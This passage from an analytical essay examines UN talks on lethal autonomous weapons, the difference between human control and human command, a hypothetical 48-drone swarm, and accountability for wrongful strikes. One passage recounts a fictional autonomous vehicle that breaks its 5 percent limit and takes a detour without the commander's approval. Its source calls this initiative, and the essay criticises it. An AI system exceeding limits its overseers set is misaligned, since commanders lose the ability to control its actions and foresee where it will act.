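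China's description of an acceptable weapon is much stricter, since people must always control the weapon and be able to suspend it at any time. The swarm without a receiver fails this test too, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. The same is true of the drones that China's state broadcaster says can carry on after losing contact with their operator.

### What the UN talks had produced by November 2026

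The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

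From 2024 to 2026 the experts met formally for 30 days to draft "elements" of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the elements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. They include a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement for human control and judgement. The group worked past its deadline on the evening of 4 September 2026 and finished early the next day.

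The last week of bargaining weakened the text. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A commander who decides before launch depends on the weapon being predictable and reliable, and investigators need its actions to be explainable and traceable if the attack goes wrong.

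According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the system chooses among them, the definition still covers the weapon. An order to destroy one battery specifies a formation, while an order to destroy any air-defence vehicle in the valley specifies a class. The chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do. The 48 drones can search for a class, so they would probably count as lethal autonomous weapons under either order.

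In the same session, Turkey, which makes military drones, said that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. Governments can therefore accept the same words and still put the human decision at very different points.

Before the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. Campaigners wanted a new treaty protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference ended early on 21 November. Governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks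 on AI killer robots*. The expert group will develop it and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia argue existing law is enough. At the end of November 2026, no treaty specified when a person must make the decision to attack.

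### Control at each attack, or command beforehand

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over weapons. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues describe it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a weapon's actions and can intervene. The operator needs training, clear information and enough time to step in. The weapon has to be predictable and well tested, and people must be accountable for it from design to retirement.

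Time for a human to step in is the hardest of these to provide for a swarm. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant oversight needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and slows the drones to the operator's speed. They also think constant oversight does not fit how armies work, because officers normally assign tasks to subordinates without supervising every action.

They propose "meaningful human command" instead, a term Devitt introduced in 2023. It extends mission command to machines that engineers have tested and certified for the task, and the commander remains responsible. Devitt compared the orders given beforehand to the advance directives in which patients record what treatment they want. The comparison also suggests a weakness, because an advance directive is most useful in situations the patient foresaw.

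Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional ground vehicle that must take an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one and tells it to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

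Hepworth and colleagues see this as the disciplined initiative that armies want from their lieutenants. But the vehicle exceeded its limit before anyone had agreed, and the detour endangered only the patient. If a swarm could cross the edge of its search area in the same way, its commander would not know at launch where it might attack. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Meaningful human command of weapons seems workable only if the order separates preferences, which the machine may trade against one another, from limits it may never cross.

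### What the commander of the 48 drones could know

The same draft suggests limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The table applies such limits to the 48 drones, on the assumption that somebody checked the battery's surroundings before launch.

| What the commander knows at 06:00 | What makes it out of date | A limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicles are an air-defence battery | Very little within the hour, unless the crew surrenders | Attack only listed types of military vehicle |
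| Where the battery is | It drives away at 06:10 | Attack only near its last known position |
| No hospital or crowd is close to it | The battery moves, or people arrive | Attack only ground that somebody has checked recently |
| Helicopters will fly up the valley at 07:00 | The flight passes, or the battalion cancels it | A fixed end time, and a way to recall the drones |

Information about a target's type stays accurate longer than other information about the target. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning but return to civilian use before the drones arrive. A weapons battery remains a military object all day, but the restriction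 on target types does not account for a hospital next to it.

Knowledge about the surroundings expires much faster. Suppose the battery drives at 30 kilometres an hour, or 500 metres a minute. The area it could have reached, and which somebody would have to check for civilians, is

area = π × (speed × time)²

This comes to about 3 square kilometres after two minutes, 13 after four and 79 after ten. Roads and hills would reduce the real figures, but doubling the delay still roughly quadruples the ground to check. After ten minutes the area is as large as the drones' search area. The commander's judgement about civilians at 06:00 was therefore valid for only a small part of the area where the drones could attack.

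A rule allowing attacks only within one kilometre of the battery's last known position would have protected the hospital, three kilometres away, but it would also have spared the battery and left the helicopters in danger. An end time of 07:20 would have stopped the drones from attacking after the flight had passed, but it would not have protected the hospital. Limiting the swarm to eight attacks before an operator looked at the results would not have prevented a first mistake, but it would have stopped all 48 drones from repeating it.

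Meaningful human control is easier to provide here than one might expect with 48 drones, because an operator has to check only six vehicles. At ten seconds each, this takes one minute. With most of an hour until the flight, a commander would have little reason to skip the check while the link works. The check helps only if the operator is prepared to doubt the software, which the Patriot crews had learned not to do.

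The two approaches lead to different results mainly when jamming cuts the link. If every attack needs a person's approval, the battery can protect itself with a jammer. If the commander's earlier order is enough, the drones may attack on outdated information. A reasonable compromise would require a person to check each vehicle while the link works. Without a link, the drones could attack only in areas that a person had recently checked, and only before the end time. This would have spared the hospital, but it would sometimes let the battery escape.

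### Who answers when no lieutenant is present

Suppose the drones do attack beside the hospital and kill patients. If a lieutenant had directed the strike, investigators could ask what the lieutenant saw and why the attack went ahead. Without that lieutenant, they have to examine decisions that many people made at different times. An engineer chose the rule of four matching sightings, a planner drew the ten-kilometre search area, and nobody loaded a map of hospitals. Officials approved the design, and the battalion commander ordered the attack. Each can argue that their own decision was reasonable and that somebody else should have noticed the problem.

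Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap because human decisions lead to every launch. They are right about that, but a court may not be able to convict any of the people who made those decisions. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and nobody in the example knew that the drones would attack beside a hospital. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this rule doesn't cover a drone's actions because a drone cannot commit a crime. The state may still be responsible for an unlawful attack, and an army can discipline people for negligence if it can establish who was negligent.

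Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit as a whole partly accountable, and would give robots the equivalent of a rank to show what they are fit to do. Unit accountability could help an army correct its procedures. But the December 2025 draft calls for individual accountability, and a rank means less for a robot because nobody can demote or court-martial it.

In practice, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the controls. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. His report is mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, but the Patriot director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand was in a similar position. Longo also warns that operators can remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. Requiring an operator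 to press "confirm" 48 times in a minute would then do more to protect the operator's superiors than the patients.

Programmers are harder to hold responsible because they may have made their choices years ago and their software changes over time. The December 2025 draft sensibly calls for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets, but an army that updates its drones every few months will be tempted to call each change minor. Senior officers are easier to identify, at least in armies where one person commands. In the PLA, a party committee may have approved the plan, which could leave no single officer to answer for it.

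An army could reduce these problems by recording who set each limit, what that person knew and when somebody last checked the information. After an attack on the hospital, investigators could then see whether the planner had ignored a map or had never received one. The final UN text no longer mentions traceability, so each army would have to choose to keep such records. That decision might fall to the officers who would have the most to explain.

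Records help only after an attack. Before an attack, soldiers have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and a lieutenant who can see that the attack would hit a hospital may recognize that the order is unlawful. If no lieutenant is present, the last person able to refuse may be a technician who enters coordinates at headquarters and sees only a search area and a list of vehicles.
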